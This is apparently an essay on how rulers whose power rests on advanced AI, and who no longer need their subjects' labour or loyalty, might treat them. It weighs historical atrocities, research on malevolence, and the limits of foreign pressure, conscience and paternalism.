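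Khmer Rouge officials had a saying for the people they drove from the cities: "To keep you is no gain, to destroy you is no loss." In fact, the government needed them. It planned to harvest three tonnes of rice per hectare, about three times the usual yield, mostly by hand, and it was killing the people who would have to do the work. As with Hitler and the Soviet prisoners, the leaders' cruelty depended on whether they believed they needed people, not on whether they actually did.

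The Khmer Rouge's first killings were partly instrumental, since some of the officers and officials it shot from the defeated government might have fought back. Its later killings are harder to explain this way. The regime expelled more than 100,000 ethnic Vietnamese in 1975 and killed nearly all of the roughly 20,000 who stayed, including children. It also held at least 12,000 prisoners, most of them its own members or their relatives, at the S-21 prison in Phnom Penh and killed almost all of them. As Arendt's theory predicts, the purges grew worse in 1977 and 1978, when no organised opposition survived inside the country.

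But the leaders seem to have believed in the plots. Interrogators at S-21 tortured prisoners for weeks or months to get long confessions of spying for the American, Soviet or Vietnamese governments. The regime kept nearly all the confessions secret and sent them to senior leaders, who read them and ordered the arrest of the people named in them. Leaders who thought their victims harmless would hardly have gone to this trouble. The Khmer Rouge had a security argument even for killing children. Another of their sayings was that whoever pulls up grass must pull up the roots.

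The terror also created real enemies. Cambodia was fighting Vietnam by 1977, and when Pol Pot purged the eastern region in 1978, the officials who escaped fled to Vietnam. They returned with the Vietnamese army, which overthrew the regime in January 1979.

In both countries, imagined threats multiplied after the leaders had destroyed the real ones, and AI could reliably remove only real threats. Leader Maynard describes a local official in Myanmar who had never met a Muslim but supported the expulsion of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, and thanked Facebook for what he took to be the truth about Muslims. A ruler who lived among machines and never met his subjects could hold equally false beliefs about them, and the engineers who controlled what he saw might have reasons to encourage those beliefs.

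AI would, however, remove one important source of suspicion. Stalin and Pol Pot killed so many officers, officials and policemen partly because those people could have betrayed them. A ruler who replaced his soldiers and officials with machines would have far fewer subordinates to suspect. He might suspect his engineers or the machines instead, but there would be fewer engineers than there had been soldiers and officials, and he could replace a machine without hurting anyone.

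### Ferocity and callousness

Fear and doctrine explain why leaders order violence, but not why guards so often add humiliation. Collins distinguishes ferocious or ritual cruelty from callousness. In the first, people deliberately hurt a victim and take satisfaction in it. In the second, an organisation causes suffering that nobody in it particularly wants or even sees.

In Collins's account, ferocity flourishes in close-knit groups with power over outsiders they despise. It was most firmly established in steeply unequal societies of lords and peasants, where people celebrated public executions. The Mongols piled up skulls to boast of the cities they had taken, but the Nazis kept their death camps secret because by then most people considered such cruelty immoral. Callousness comes from bureaucracy, whose long chains of command separate the person who decides from the person who suffers.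 Collins's examples of callousness include economic sanctions, which fall mainly on the poor, and the crowding of deported people into trains without food, water or heat.

This distinction differs from the one between active cruelty and neglect, because sending people into a desert without water is active cruelty even if nobody enjoys it. Collins (1974), in *Three faces of cruelty*, adds a third kind, ascetic cruelty, practised by people who impose their own self-denial on others. He warns that when a revolutionary movement wins, its asceticism easily merges with the callousness of an established bureaucracy. The Khmer Rouge, who abolished money, private property and family meals, fit this description well.

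Automation would make callousness worse. Collins calls drone warfare "fighting in an ultra-bureaucratic mode", and a police force of machines would go further, since nobody would have to be present. The effect on ferocity is less clear. The American guards at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq treated humiliating prisoners as a party and photographed each other doing it. Machines would not do this unless somebody told them to. But Collins also describes how callousness can revive ferocity, because people who have gone without food and water become sick and dirty, and those who see them feel disgust instead of pity. In 1915 people along the route of the Armenian deportations attacked the starving families as they passed. AI might prevent such attacks by keeping everyone away from the victims, but this would also stop anyone from giving them water.

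### Violence as a duty

Most people who take part in mass killing are not sadists. Leader Maynard reports that secret police forces and armies sometimes go to great lengths to keep out sadists and psychopaths. The anthropologist Alan Fiske and the psychologist Tage Rai argue in *Virtuous Violence* (2014) that most violence comes from people who feel that it is right or even a duty. In their view, people use violence to create, protect or repair relationships, as when a father beats a disobedient son, a gang avenges one of its members, or a king punishes a traitor. During the war, Himmler told his SS men that they had the moral right to destroy the Jews but no right to take even one of their cigarettes for themselves.

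Fiske and Rai's theory is so broad that almost any violence might fit it, and killers have obvious reasons to describe their motives as noble. But later experiments support part of it. In *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence* (2017), Rai, Piercarlo Valdesolo and Jesse Graham found that describing victims as less than human made people more willing to harm them for money, but not for moral reasons. People who punish want the victim to understand and to suffer, so they have to think of the victim as a person.

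A ruler who no longer dealt with ordinary people might come to think of them as less than human. According to these experiments, this would make him more willing to hurt them for gain, but not more eager to punish them. Punishment is a greater danger from a ruler who still cares what his subjects think of him, because he may have a man flogged for mocking him even if the man poses no threat.

### Rulers who want people to suffer

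Some rulers may want to hurt people without any such justification. In *What is malevolence?*, David Althaus, who studies long-term risks, and his co-authors define malevolence as a tendency to disvalue other people's well-being or to fail to value it. A ruler who fails to value his subjects' well-being will neglect them when they are no use to him, but one who disvalues it will make an effort to hurt them. In the decision model, this second ruler's regard, *R*, is below zero.

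Althaus and his co-authors collected figures on how common such traits are. The last three rows come from a survey of more than 37,000 people in over 30 countries.

| Measure | Share of people |
|---|---|
| Psychopathy, averaged over 16 samples and several tests | 4.5% |
| Psychopathy, by a checklist that gives weight to criminal behaviour | 1.2% |
| Narcissistic personality disorder in a large American survey | 6.2%, or 1% under a stricter rule |
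| Would like to make some people suffer, even if it meant going to hell with them | 16.7% |
| Deny that hurting people would make them very uncomfortable | 11.8% |
| Would take a punch if someone they disliked would then receive two | 21.1% |

The survey answers probably exaggerate how many people would really be cruel. Agreeing with a survey statement has no consequences, some people give silly answers on purpose, and someone who wants "some people" to suffer may be thinking of a murderer. Even so, a ruler who wanted "some people" to suffer would be free to decide who they were.

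The evidence that such traits are more common among the powerful is suggestive but thin. Psychopathy was nearly three times as common in samples of managers, executives and other professionals, at 12.9 per cent. Candidates for German state parliaments scored between 0.5 and 0.7 points higher than German students on a five-point scale of dark traits, but they were not yet rulers, and students do not represent the public. People with these traits tend to want power more and may be better at manipulating others to get it, although the impulsive ones often end up in prison. Nearly all the data come from Western democracies, and Althaus and his co-authors warn that autocracies may select for malevolence much more strongly.

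A rough calculation shows why this matters if AI concentrates power. About 3 per cent of the people who took an online test of dark traits gave answers that the essay considers worrying in anyone with great influence over advanced AI. If such people were three times as likely as others to become rulers, they would make up about 8.5 per cent of rulers:

*(0.03 × 3) / (0.03 × 3 + 0.97) ≈ 0.085*

A world with twenty separately chosen rulers would then have an 83 per cent chance of including at least one, while a world with a single ruler would have an 8.5 per cent chance of having one in charge of everybody.

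A commenter on *What is malevolence?* objected that colonial powers kept their colonies as long as they were profitable, and that malevolence had little to do with it. The rubber terror in the Congo supports this view, since it began with the demand for rubber, but profit can't explain the Khmer Rouge's S-21 prison. Malevolence is also compatible with sincere belief. *What is malevolence?* notes that Stalin probably had strong dark traits and also repeatedly risked prison and death for communism. A malevolent person could make use of all the features that Althaus has since attributed to history's most destructive ideologies: complete certainty, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a willingness to use any means.

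### What independence would do to each motive

| Motive | Effect of independence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting labour or taxes | Weakens it | The ruler no longer needs either |
| Stopping real opponents | Weakens it only if they could do no damage while free | Otherwise the police have to keep catching them |
| Fear of subordinates | Weakens it | Machines replace most of the people who could betray the ruler |
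| Fear of imagined enemies | Leaves it mostly alone | The fear comes from beliefs, which being safe may not change |
| Carrying out a doctrine | Leaves the motive alone but sets the ruler free to act on it | Fewer people have to agree |
| Revenge, punishment and enjoyment | Leaves the motive alone but sets the ruler free to act on it | Fewer people have to agree |

Independence would therefore remove many ordinary reasons for violence but make it easier to act on rarer ones. In the decision model, a ruler who faces no threat and wants nobody's land kills people only if his hatred of them exceeds *K*, the cost of killing. AI would lower *K*, so a milder hatred would be enough.

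It is hard to say how much difference obedient machines would make. Stalin and Pol Pot found plenty of people to do their killing, and Hitler had the Jews killed even when Germany badly needed workers. Machines might have let these men kill faster, but they were able to carry out mass killings without them. AI would make a greater difference to rulers who had as much hatred for some of their subjects but whose generals would have refused to kill them. Nobody knows how many such rulers there have been, because a massacre that a ruler didn't dare to order leaves hardly any evidence.

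## Judging what outside pressure could still do

Generals who refuse to carry out a massacre protect people only while the ruler needs generals. Foreign governments might still stop a ruler who needs nobody at home, as long as he needs something from abroad or fears what they could do to him. In the decision model, the threat of foreign retaliation is part of *K*, which is what a ruler loses by killing or expelling people. The model includes no such loss for neglect, which is realistic because foreign governments seldom punish a ruler for closing clinics.

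### Invasion

The threat of invasion restrains a ruler only if he believes that another state could defeat him and would accept the losses. Two invasions ended mass killing in 1979. Vietnam drove the Khmer Rouge from power in Cambodia in January. In April, Tanzanian troops and Ugandan exiles took the capital of Uganda, whose dictator, Idi Amin, had killed between 100,000 and 500,000 people in eight years. But no country sent an army against either regime while it killed only inside its own borders. The invasions came after the Khmer Rouge had massacred Vietnamese villagers across the border and Amin's army had invaded Tanzania in October 1978.

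Vietnam occupied Cambodia for ten years and kept fighting what was left of the Khmer Rouge, but killing on the earlier scale did not resume. In Uganda, Milton Obote took power after a disputed election in 1980, and his army's war against rebels may have killed as many people as Amin did.

In 2011, foreign governments intervened in Libya because they feared a massacre. Muammar Gaddafi's troops were approaching Benghazi, the centre of an uprising against him, when the United Nations Security Council authorised force to protect civilians. NATO "became the rebels' air-force", as the political scientist Andrew Kydd put it, and rebels killed Gaddafi that October. No foreign army stayed to keep order, and by 2014 the country was in a second civil war. The political scientist Alan Kuperman argued in 2013 that the government had nearly won when the bombing began, and that NATO made the war about six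 times as long and at least seven times as deadly. His estimate assumes that Gaddafi would have spared Benghazi's civilians, which nobody can check.

Intervention can also do harm before it happens. Rebels who expect a rescue may start a war they would otherwise have avoided, and a government that expects an invasion may hurry to finish the killing. *Managing threat, cost, and incentive to kill* (2011) finds that interventions between 1955 and 2005 tended to increase killing at first. It also finds that impartial missions did most to reduce killing over a longer period, because perpetrators came to believe they could not succeed.

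Matthew Krain, also a political scientist, reached a different conclusion after studying every genocide and politicide (the mass killing of political opponents) under way between 1955 and 1997. He rated each year on an eleven-step scale from under 300 deaths to over 256,000. ScienceBlog's *Direct military interventions can slow or stop genocide* reports that only interventions that openly opposed the perpetrator helped. In a typical case, even one such intervention made the killing less likely to escalate and more likely to decline, and each further one improved those odds. Impartial missions had no clear effect. Krain found no general sign that opposing the perpetrators made things worse.

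Governments choose where to intervene, though, and may prefer wars they expect to win, which would make intervention look more effective than it is. Peace Science Digest describes research in which force helped only when the killers chose victims by ethnic or similar identity. The World Peace Foundation's *How Mass Atrocities End* gives more weight to domestic politics than to foreign action. Before the 1990s, it concludes, atrocities mostly ended when the perpetrators had got what they wanted by overwhelming force. The evidence suggests that opposing a killer by force can save lives, but governments have seldom tried it for the victims' sake.

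### Publicity

Leopold II lost the Congo partly because of publicity. Edmund Morel, a shipping clerk, noticed that ships arrived from the colony with rubber and ivory but returned with little except guns and ammunition. He built a campaign in Britain and the United States, helped by a British consul's 1904 report and missionaries' photographs of mutilated villagers. In 1908 Belgium took the colony from its king, and the worst of the violence over rubber ended, but forced labour continued. The villagers had no leverage over Leopold, but he needed Belgian money and other governments' recognition of his claim.

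Publicity therefore works on rulers who want to be admired, or who rely on somebody who can be shocked. Krain tested its effect in 2012 on the genocides and politicides of 1976 to 2008, using the same scale of deaths. He measured criticism by human rights organisations such as Amnesty International, Western news media and the United Nations, and found that killing became less severe after more criticism. The worst atrocities attract the most criticism, which should hide any benefit. But killing usually declines after a peak anyway, so criticism could appear to help even if it didn't.

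The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's research review *Naming and shaming* found mixed results on whether publicity helps prevent mass atrocities, and little evidence on what makes it work. The research in Peace Science Digest found that publicity helped only in politicides, the mass killing of political opponents, which is the opposite of the result for force. A government that kills opponents may be weighing the consequences for itself, while one that kills an ethnic group may have supporters who approve. If so, publicity would do least to prevent ideological killing, the kind that an independent ruler would be freest to carry out.

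### Sanctions

Sanctions can restrain a ruler only if he needs the money or goods they cut off. South Africa's white government needed foreign credit. In 1985 the American bank Chase Manhattan refused to renew its short-term loans, other banks followed, and the government had to suspend repayments. The need for credit was one of several reasons it later negotiated an end to apartheid.

The average record of sanctions is much worse. Using data from 1981 to 2000, Peksen's *Better or worse?* (2009) found that governments under economic sanctions committed more killings, torture, disappearances and political imprisonment. Broad sanctions did more damage than selective ones, and sanctions meant to protect human rights also made abuses worse. According to Poliscidata, sanctions aimed at particular leaders in Africa between 1992 and 2008 did no better than conventional ones.

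Sanctions may appear to cause abuse because governments that already abuse people are more likely to be sanctioned. *Precision-Guided or Blunt?* (Gutmann, Neuenkirch and Neumeier, 2016) covers 235 country-years of American sanctions, 113 of which had human rights as a stated justification. When it estimated the effect from features that make American sanctions more or less likely, such as a country's distance from the United States and its votes at the United Nations, it no longer found harm to basic rights, and it found that women's rights improved. But this method works only if distance and votes are related to abuse solely through sanctions, which is doubtful. Krain's *The effect of economic sanctions on the severity of genocides or politicides* found that sanctions made such killings neither more nor less severe.

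Sanctions may increase repression. Liou, Murdie and Peksen (2021), in *Revisiting the Causal Links between Economic Sanctions and Human Rights Violations*, trace much of this effect to unrest, which the government then suppresses, and to lost revenue, which makes its security forces harder to supervise. A ruler with obedient machines and domestic revenue from AI might face neither problem. Sanctions would then give him less reason to repress people, but also less reason to change his behaviour.

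Ordinary people could still die for lack of medicine under sanctions. In *Effects of international sanctions on age-specific mortality*, Rodríguez, Rendón and Weisbrot (2025) compared death rates in 152 countries between 1971 and 2021. Sanctions raised deaths of children under five by about 9 per cent and deaths of people aged 60 to 80 by about 2 per cent. Infant deaths were about 6 per cent higher in the first three years of sanctions and over 10 per cent higher after the sixth. The researchers estimate that unilateral sanctions, imposed by the United States or the European Union without the United Nations, caused 564,258 deaths a year between 2012 and 2021. The uncertainty range is about 368,000 to 761,000. Battles killed around 106,000 people a year in the same period.

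About three-quarters of the estimated deaths from sanctions since 1970 were among children under 15 and people over 60. Even a ruler who depends on workers and soldiers loses little in the short run when children and older people die. Most of the suffering from sanctions therefore falls on the people least able to make him change course.

There are good reasons to doubt the exact number. Countries that quarrel with Washington may also manage their economies badly, and bad management can kill people with or without sanctions. Rodríguez and colleagues tried to separate the two, and most of their estimates held when they controlled for trade and economic policy. They found no clear effect of United Nations sanctions, but cannot rule out a large one. The Center for Economic and Policy Research, a think tank, financially supported two of the three researchers during the work, and Rodríguez is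 an expert witness in litigation over Venezuela. Weisbrot and Jeffrey Sachs had earlier estimated that sanctions on Venezuela caused more than 40,000 deaths, using a method that Brookings' *Revisiting the evidence* calls unfit for the purpose.

Iran has been under sanctions for decades, but its life expectancy shows no clear break when they changed, as Majdzadeh (2026) points out in *Life expectancy is a late signal of sanctions-related harm*. He thinks the harm may appear first as medicine shortages and interrupted treatment. A wider review by Pinna Pintor, Suhrcke and Hamelmann (2023), *The impact of economic sanctions on health and health systems*, found consistent harm in 21 of 27 studies, but most of the evidence had serious weaknesses.

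The most famous figures on child deaths in Iraq under sanctions were fraudulent. A 1999 survey by Unicef and Saddam Hussein's government reported that child mortality in most of the country almost doubled in 1991, from 59 to 116 deaths per thousand births, and reached 142 by 1998. Three later surveys put the rate in the late 1990s at around 40. Dyson and Cetorelli (2017), in *Changing views on child mortality and economic sanctions in Iraq*, conclude that the government rigged the survey to get the sanctions lifted. The government had also begun giving every household food rations soon after the sanctions started, because Iraq imported about 70 per cent of its food. Saddam still had reasons to fear a hungry population. A ruler without such fears might let children die and publish the true figures to get sanctions lifted.

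### Aid and trade with conditions

Serbia handed over its former president, Slobodan Milošević, for trial in June 2001, the day before a conference at which donors pledged more than a billion dollars. The United States had made its support depend on cooperation with the war crimes tribunal. Conditions like this work when a government wants what foreigners offer more than it wants to keep doing what they object to. Milošević had already lost power, so his successors gave up very little by handing him over.

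Taking aid away can hurt the people it was meant to help. Rodríguez and colleagues cite research by Gibson and others that found that suspending aid increased deaths of mothers and infants.

Aid without conditions could do more against neglect. If foreigners pay for a person's upkeep, *U* falls to zero in the decision model, and providing beats neglect whenever *T + R* is above zero. A ruler with even slight regard for his people would then let the aid workers in. One who hated the recipients, or thought the aid workers were spies, might still refuse. Foreigners could therefore relieve some of the neglect caused by indifference without any leverage over the ruler, as long as they kept paying.

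### Prosecution

The International Criminal Court (ICC) has no police, so it can try only people whom some government arrests. Rodrigo Duterte, president of the Philippines from 2016 to 2022, led a "war on drugs" in which the police admitted killing over 6,000 people. Human rights groups estimate the total at up to 30,000. Duterte withdrew the Philippines from the ICC in 2019, but the court kept jurisdiction over killings committed while the country was a member.

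For several years that made no difference. His successor, Ferdinand Marcos Jr, governed in alliance with Duterte's daughter Sara and refused to cooperate with the court. Then the alliance broke down. Judges issued a secret warrant on 7 March 2025, Philippine police arrested Duterte at Manila airport four days later, and the court had him in custody on 12 March. In April 2026 judges confirmed three counts of crimes against humanity, and in September they found him fit to stand trial, according to the ICC's *Situation in the Philippines* (2026).

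Duterte pleaded not guilty when his trial opened on 30 November (*Duterte pleads not guilty at start of blockbuster ICC trial*, 2026). More than 500 alleged victims will be represented in court, and CNA expects proceedings to run well into 2027 (*Ex-Philippine leader Duterte faces ICC murder trial*, 2026). He is in his eighties and in poor health, so he may not live to hear a verdict.

The court got custody of Duterte because he had left office and a political enemy controlled the police. Sudan's Omar al-Bashir ruled for ten years after the court first issued a warrant for him in 2009. Vladimir Putin, wanted since 2023, visited Mongolia the next year without being arrested, although Mongolia, as a member of the court, had a duty to arrest him.

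A ruler will therefore fear prosecution if he expects to lose power one day, or wants to travel. AI that made him impossible to remove would take away most of that fear. If it only made removal less likely, the threat of a trial might give him another reason to stay in power. Automated police could make a conviction easier, because they might keep a record of every order. But whoever overthrew him would have to get to the records before he deleted them.

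### Refuge

Other countries can take people in without any leverage over their ruler, provided those people can get out. Leaving might be easier if the ruler didn't need them. East Germany built the Berlin Wall in 1961 after about 3 million people had left, many of them young and skilled. A ruler who had no use for workers would have less reason to build a wall, and might be glad to see people go, as Idi Amin was when he expelled Uganda's Asians in 1972.

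A ruler who no longer needs his subjects loses nothing when they leave, so refuge elsewhere would protect only those who find it and would no longer restrain how he treats the rest. When Black workers, whose labor was still needed, left the cotton South, the threat of losing more of them may have made white southerners less violent.

The main difficulty for Jews trying to leave Germany in the 1930s was finding a country that would admit them. The Nazi government was trying to drive them out, and more than half had left before it banned emigration in October 1941. Many others applied for visas but could not get them. When 32 countries met in Évian in 1938 to discuss the refugees, hardly any offered to take more. If AI made labour worthless everywhere, host countries would lose one selfish reason to admit people.

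### Which levers would survive advanced AI

The table shows how well each lever would work in three situations. The last column covers the case where foreign governments also no longer need their own people.

| Lever | Ruler rents AI from abroad | Ruler has his own AI and is too strong to attack | Foreign rulers don't need their people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invasion | Survives | Fails | Costs fewer lives, but needs a government that wants to invade |
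| Publicity | Survives if it shocks the supplier's voters or customers | Works only if he wants allies or admiration | Mostly fails |
| Sanctions, including on chips and models | Quick against rented models, slow against stored chips | Affect only what he still imports | Survive as weapons against rivals |
| Conditions on aid and trade | Survive | Work only if he wants foreign money or markets | Serve the foreign rulers' own interests |
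| Prosecution | Works after he falls | Fails while he rules | Reaches mainly defeated enemies |
| Refuge | Survives | Survives unless he closes the border | Depends on the host's goodwill |

### When chips or models come from abroad

A supplier that rents AI to a ruler has more power over him than any grain exporter had, because it can stop the service at once. But it might not use that power to help his subjects. Britain had similar power in Oman, where its officers led much of the army, and it backed Qaboos's coup because it wanted to win the war in Dhofar. Omanis benefited because neglecting them had become a military problem.

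Technology companies and governments have already acted against abuse a few times. In October 2019 the United States restricted exports to 28 Chinese police bodies and companies, including the camera maker Hikvision, over the repression of Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang. Hikvision kept growing. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military unit after the Guardian reported that the unit was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on its servers. The newspaper also reported that the unit had quickly moved the data elsewhere. A supplier has to learn about the abuse before it can act, and cutting off a customer doesn't restrain them if they can switch to a rival.

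Chips are harder to replace, but an embargo on them could hurt the wrong people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that surveillance and automated police use 5 per cent of a country's AI chips, hospitals and businesses use the rest, and a fifth of the remaining chips fail each year. If the ruler gives the police whatever they need, the share of the original stock still working after *n* years is

*0.8ⁿ*

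The stockpile of chips would take about thirteen years to fall to 5 per cent. Hospitals and businesses would lose nearly all their chips before the police lost any. In 2024, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the RAND Corporation proposed a faster mechanism, in which chips stop working properly unless the seller renews a licence. That would let a foreign government disable a stockpile, though it would still need some way to spare the hospitals. A ruler who saw the danger would also buy other chips if he could.

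### When the state is too strong to attack

No foreign army has invaded a nuclear power to stop it from killing its own people. A state that led the world in AI might be just as safe from invasion, and might also be able to punish anyone who put sanctions on it. The United States, which is not a member of the International Criminal Court (ICC), put sanctions on the court's chief prosecutor and several of its judges in 2025. Even with good evidence, a court would have trouble trying the ruler of a state that led the world in AI.

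Publicity has sometimes influenced states that nobody could attack. In 1952 the American Justice Department urged the Supreme Court to rule against segregated schools, partly because racial discrimination provided "grist for the Communist propaganda mills". The United States was competing with the Soviet Union for allies in Asia and Africa. But it also mattered that Black Americans had brought the case and that courts could decide it. A ruler who wanted no allies, or could force them to obey, would have less reason to care about his reputation.

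Outside pressure can also be too slow. Vietnam and Tanzania took months to prepare and win their wars, and sanctions take years. If machines could find and kill a minority within days, the first increase in killing that may follow an intervention could be enough to wipe out the whole group.

### When foreign rulers don't need their people either

Much of the pressure to protect other countries' subjects has come from voters, churches and newspapers. The British government pressed for an end to abuses in the Congo because its own citizens insisted. Governments that no longer answered to their citizens could ignore the next such campaign, and might prefer not to set a precedent for interfering with rulers. But Vietnam, a dictatorship, overthrew Pol Pot for the sake of its own security, as Tanzania did Idi Amin. Rulers would still have rivals after AI, but those rivals would help a ruler's victims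 only where they gained by it.

Automation would also remove one obstacle to rescue, the fear of losing soldiers. After 18 American soldiers died in a battle in Mogadishu in October 1993, the United States withdrew from Somalia. The following year it kept out of Rwanda, where extremists killed at least half a million people, most of them Tutsi, in about a hundred days. A government with robot soldiers would risk fewer of its own people's lives, which would make it easier to rescue people abroad if it cared about them, but also easier to conquer them.

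All of these forms of pressure require another country that is strong enough to apply them, or at least willing to take people in. In the scenario in Forethought's newsletter, where fewer than 25 people control humanity's future, there might be no such country left.

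## Judging whether conscience, legitimacy and paternalism would restrain a ruler

If no other country were strong enough to restrain a ruler, his subjects' fate would depend on what he felt and believed. He might be unable to bear letting them die (conscience), want to have a right to rule (legitimacy), or accept a duty to care for people who have no say in government (paternalism). Most rulers have claimed all three motives, but they have usually also gained materially from kindness, since well-fed peasants pay more tax than starving ones. The most informative cases are those in which rulers lost something by showing restraint and gained nothing material in return.

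### Britain's campaign against the slave trade

When Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807, British ships had been carrying about half of the enslaved people who crossed the Atlantic, and British colonies grew 55 per cent of the world's sugar. Britain then spent sixty years bribing and forcing other countries to stop too. Kaufmann and Pape (1999), in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, estimate that the campaign killed about 5,000 Britons, mainly through disease, and cost 1.78 per cent of national income a year. They know of no more expensive moral action by one country on behalf of foreigners. By comparison, rich countries gave 0.23 per cent of their income between 1975 and 1996 in untied aid, which the recipient can spend wherever it likes.

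About three-quarters of the 1.78 per cent is business that British traders and shippers lost, so the estimate depends on how much they would have earned without the ban. The losses that Kaufmann and Pape list add up to 1.95 per cent, and they match the 1.78 per cent total only if exports to West Africa are left out. The treasury paid for the navy, diplomacy and compensation to slave owners, and it lost customs duties. Together these came to 0.22 per cent, almost exactly what rich countries later gave in aid. Merchants, their employees and everyone who bought sugar bore the rest.

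Many Britons knew that abolition would cost them money. In Sheffield, 769 cutlers petitioned against the slave trade in 1789, even though they said they expected to lose exports to Africa if it ended. The £20 million in compensation to slave owners in 1833 shocked a Parliament that was trying to save money.

Mullen (2021), in *Henry Dundas*, groups historians' other explanations into humanitarian principle, economic convenience and resistance by enslaved people. The best-known economic explanation is Eric Williams's 1944 argument that the sugar colonies were already in decline. Kaufmann and Pape reply that sugar production reached a record in 1805 and that historians now regard Williams's argument as discredited. French and American observers suspected that Britain wanted control of the seas, but the African naval bases it acquired had almost no other use at the time. The historian Robin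 Blackburn sees abolition as imperial policy, and writes in *Gunboat Abolitionism* that by 1807 Parliament knew the United States was likely to end slave imports and wanted to deny it the moral credit.

That rivalry could help explain when the ban came, but it hardly explains sixty years of expense. At their peak, the patrols used more than 14 per cent of the Royal Navy's fleet, and some politicians tried to end them. The economic historians Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan studied the votes on whether to do so and found that ideology best explained who supported the patrols, according to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025).

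Moral conviction did change British policy, but it was mostly the conviction of people outside the government. Only about thirty members of the House of Commons were firmly committed to abolition. The campaign's strength came from Protestant Dissenters, who worshipped outside the Church of England and had little political power before 1832. In 1791 and 1792, nearly a fifth of adult men signed petitions for abolition. Kaufmann and Pape argue that the conservatives who dominated Parliament gave way in 1807 partly because abolition made them look responsive and was safer than wider reform. After 1832, Dissenters made up about a fifth of the electorate and could decide close elections. *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* (2012) adds that governments feared losing prestige if they gave up.

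The British government listened to the petitions because it needed public order and votes. A ruler who needed neither could have ignored the petitions. Similarly, Hitler may have halted the gassing of disabled Germans because he needed their families.

The abolitionists' motives were also narrower than concern for all humanity. Many believed that God would punish England for slavery, and they saw abolition as part of cleansing their own society of corruption. AI would not remove this restraint, because a believing ruler with an army of machines would still have reason to fear God. But that fear protects only the people the ruler believes God wants protected, and other rulers have burned heretics because they feared the same punishment.

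### Giving to strangers

Experiments can test whether conscience restrains people who face no votes or petitions. In a dictator game, an experimenter gives one person some money and lets that person decide how much to hand to an anonymous stranger, who has no say. Christoph Engel (2011) combined the results of more than a hundred papers and found that people gave away 28 per cent on average. About 36 per cent gave nothing, 17 per cent shared equally and 5 per cent gave everything.

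A country with one ruler gets one draw from this distribution, so the average is a less reliable guide than it would be for a country with thousands of rulers. More than a third of the people in the distribution gave nothing. They wouldn't necessarily let someone starve, since the stranger in these games is usually another student who needs the money no more than they do. Engel found that people gave more when the recipient seemed to deserve it.

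Some of the generosity is for show. When Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues (1994) ran a game in which not even the experimenter could find out who had given what, giving fell by about half, but the rest persisted. A ruler who cared about nobody's opinion would have no reason to share just to look good.

Rulers can also take from their subjects, which the standard dictator game doesn't allow. In a version by the economist John List (2007), 71 per cent of people gave something when they could only give, but 35 per cent did when they could also take a dollar from the stranger, and 10 per cent when they could take five. Engel's analysis had found that letting people take had no significant effect. FORRT's *Dictator games*, an entry in a database of replications, reports that Zhang and Ortmann (2014) re-examined the analysis and found that the option to take clearly reduced giving, though Engel's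 other results were robust. How much people give therefore depends partly on what they think is appropriate in the situation, and a ruler's advisers may tell him that taking is appropriate.

### Experiments on power

In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015), Samuel Bendahan and colleagues let some participants decide what they and their followers would be paid. These leaders could earn more by choosing options that left the group as a whole with less. Those with more followers, or with more freedom to choose, did this more often. People who had scored well on honesty behaved better at first, but having power corrupted them too.

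But power affects people differently. Serena Chen and colleagues (2001) seated some students in a professor's chair, to make them feel powerful, and let them divide a set of tasks between themselves and another student. Compared with similar students in an ordinary chair, those who generally felt responsible for other people's needs took on more of the work, while those who thought of relationships as exchanges left more of it to the other student.

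These studies suggest that a ruler's character matters more as other restraints disappear. But participants had only a little power, for about an hour, in a laboratory where someone else was in charge, so the studies can't show how decades in power would change a ruler's character.

### Famine relief under the Qing

China's Qing dynasty ran one of the largest relief systems of any state before the twentieth century. Its "ever-normal" granaries bought grain cheaply after the harvest and sold or lent it in spring, when prices were high. They also gave grain away after disasters. In the late eighteenth century, state granaries held between 30 and 45 million *shi* (a *shi* is about 100 litres), or only 10 to 15 litres for each of roughly 300 million people, so the system could deal with a regional famine but not a national one.

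It worked well in 1743 and 1744, when drought ruined harvests around Beijing. Mike Davis, drawing on research by the historian Pierre-Étienne Will, reports in *Late Victorian Holocausts* (2001) that the state kept two million peasants alive for eight months, mostly with grain from outside the drought area. Officials went from house to house to classify families by need, gave children half an adult's ration, and did not require the hungry to work for their food.

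Chinese political thought had long held that a ruler must nourish the people, and that Heaven could withdraw its mandate from one who failed. But the Qing dynasty also had material reasons to follow this teaching. The land tax brought in nearly three-quarters of its revenue in the 1750s, and farmers who wandered off in search of food paid none. Its Manchu rulers, a small minority who had conquered China in the previous century, also had reason to fear revolt. Ruixue Jia (2014) studied 267 Chinese prefectures over four centuries and found that severe drought more than doubled the chance of a peasant revolt until farmers began to grow sweet potatoes, which survive drought better.

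Relief therefore served revenue, order and doctrine at once, so its success doesn't show which mattered most. Rations for widows and the old are the best evidence for a sense of duty, because these people paid little tax and rarely rebelled. But their sons paid tax and sometimes rebelled, so even this evidence is ambiguous.

By the time drought struck northern China again in 1876, rebellions and foreign wars had drained the treasury and most of the granaries were in poor condition. At least 9 million people died. The doctrine had not changed, but famine relief now competed with other uses of the money. In *Tears from Iron* (2008), the historian Kathryn Edgerton-Tarpley describes how officials argued over whether to spend coastal defence funds on relief. A ruler with AI, however rich, could face the same choice if he feared a rival's AI.

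Paternalism also failed to protect people a ruler no longer regarded as his subjects. The Qianlong emperor, who had fed hungry subjects in the relief of 1743, conquered the Dzungars, a Mongol people of Central Asia, in 1755. When some of them rebelled, he ordered his generals to kill their young and able-bodied men. Within fifteen years of the relief, most of a population of perhaps 600,000 had been massacred, had died of smallpox or had fled.

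Oman's welfare state outlived the rebellion that prompted it, so it may be better evidence that rulers can keep providing for their subjects out of duty once they no longer fear them. But Oman's rulers still needed Omani soldiers and officials, so no case examined here shows paternalism protecting people whom the ruler did not need at all.

### Whose belief makes a government legitimate

Subjects who think a government has a right to rule obey it without constant policing. In *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), a study of Chicago residents, the psychologist Tom Tyler found that people who regarded the authorities as legitimate were more likely to obey the law, whether or not they expected to be caught. A ruler who wants this willing obedience has a reason to behave as his subjects think a ruler should. But willing obedience is valuable mainly because policing is expensive, so if machines made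 policing cheap, he could do without his subjects' approval.

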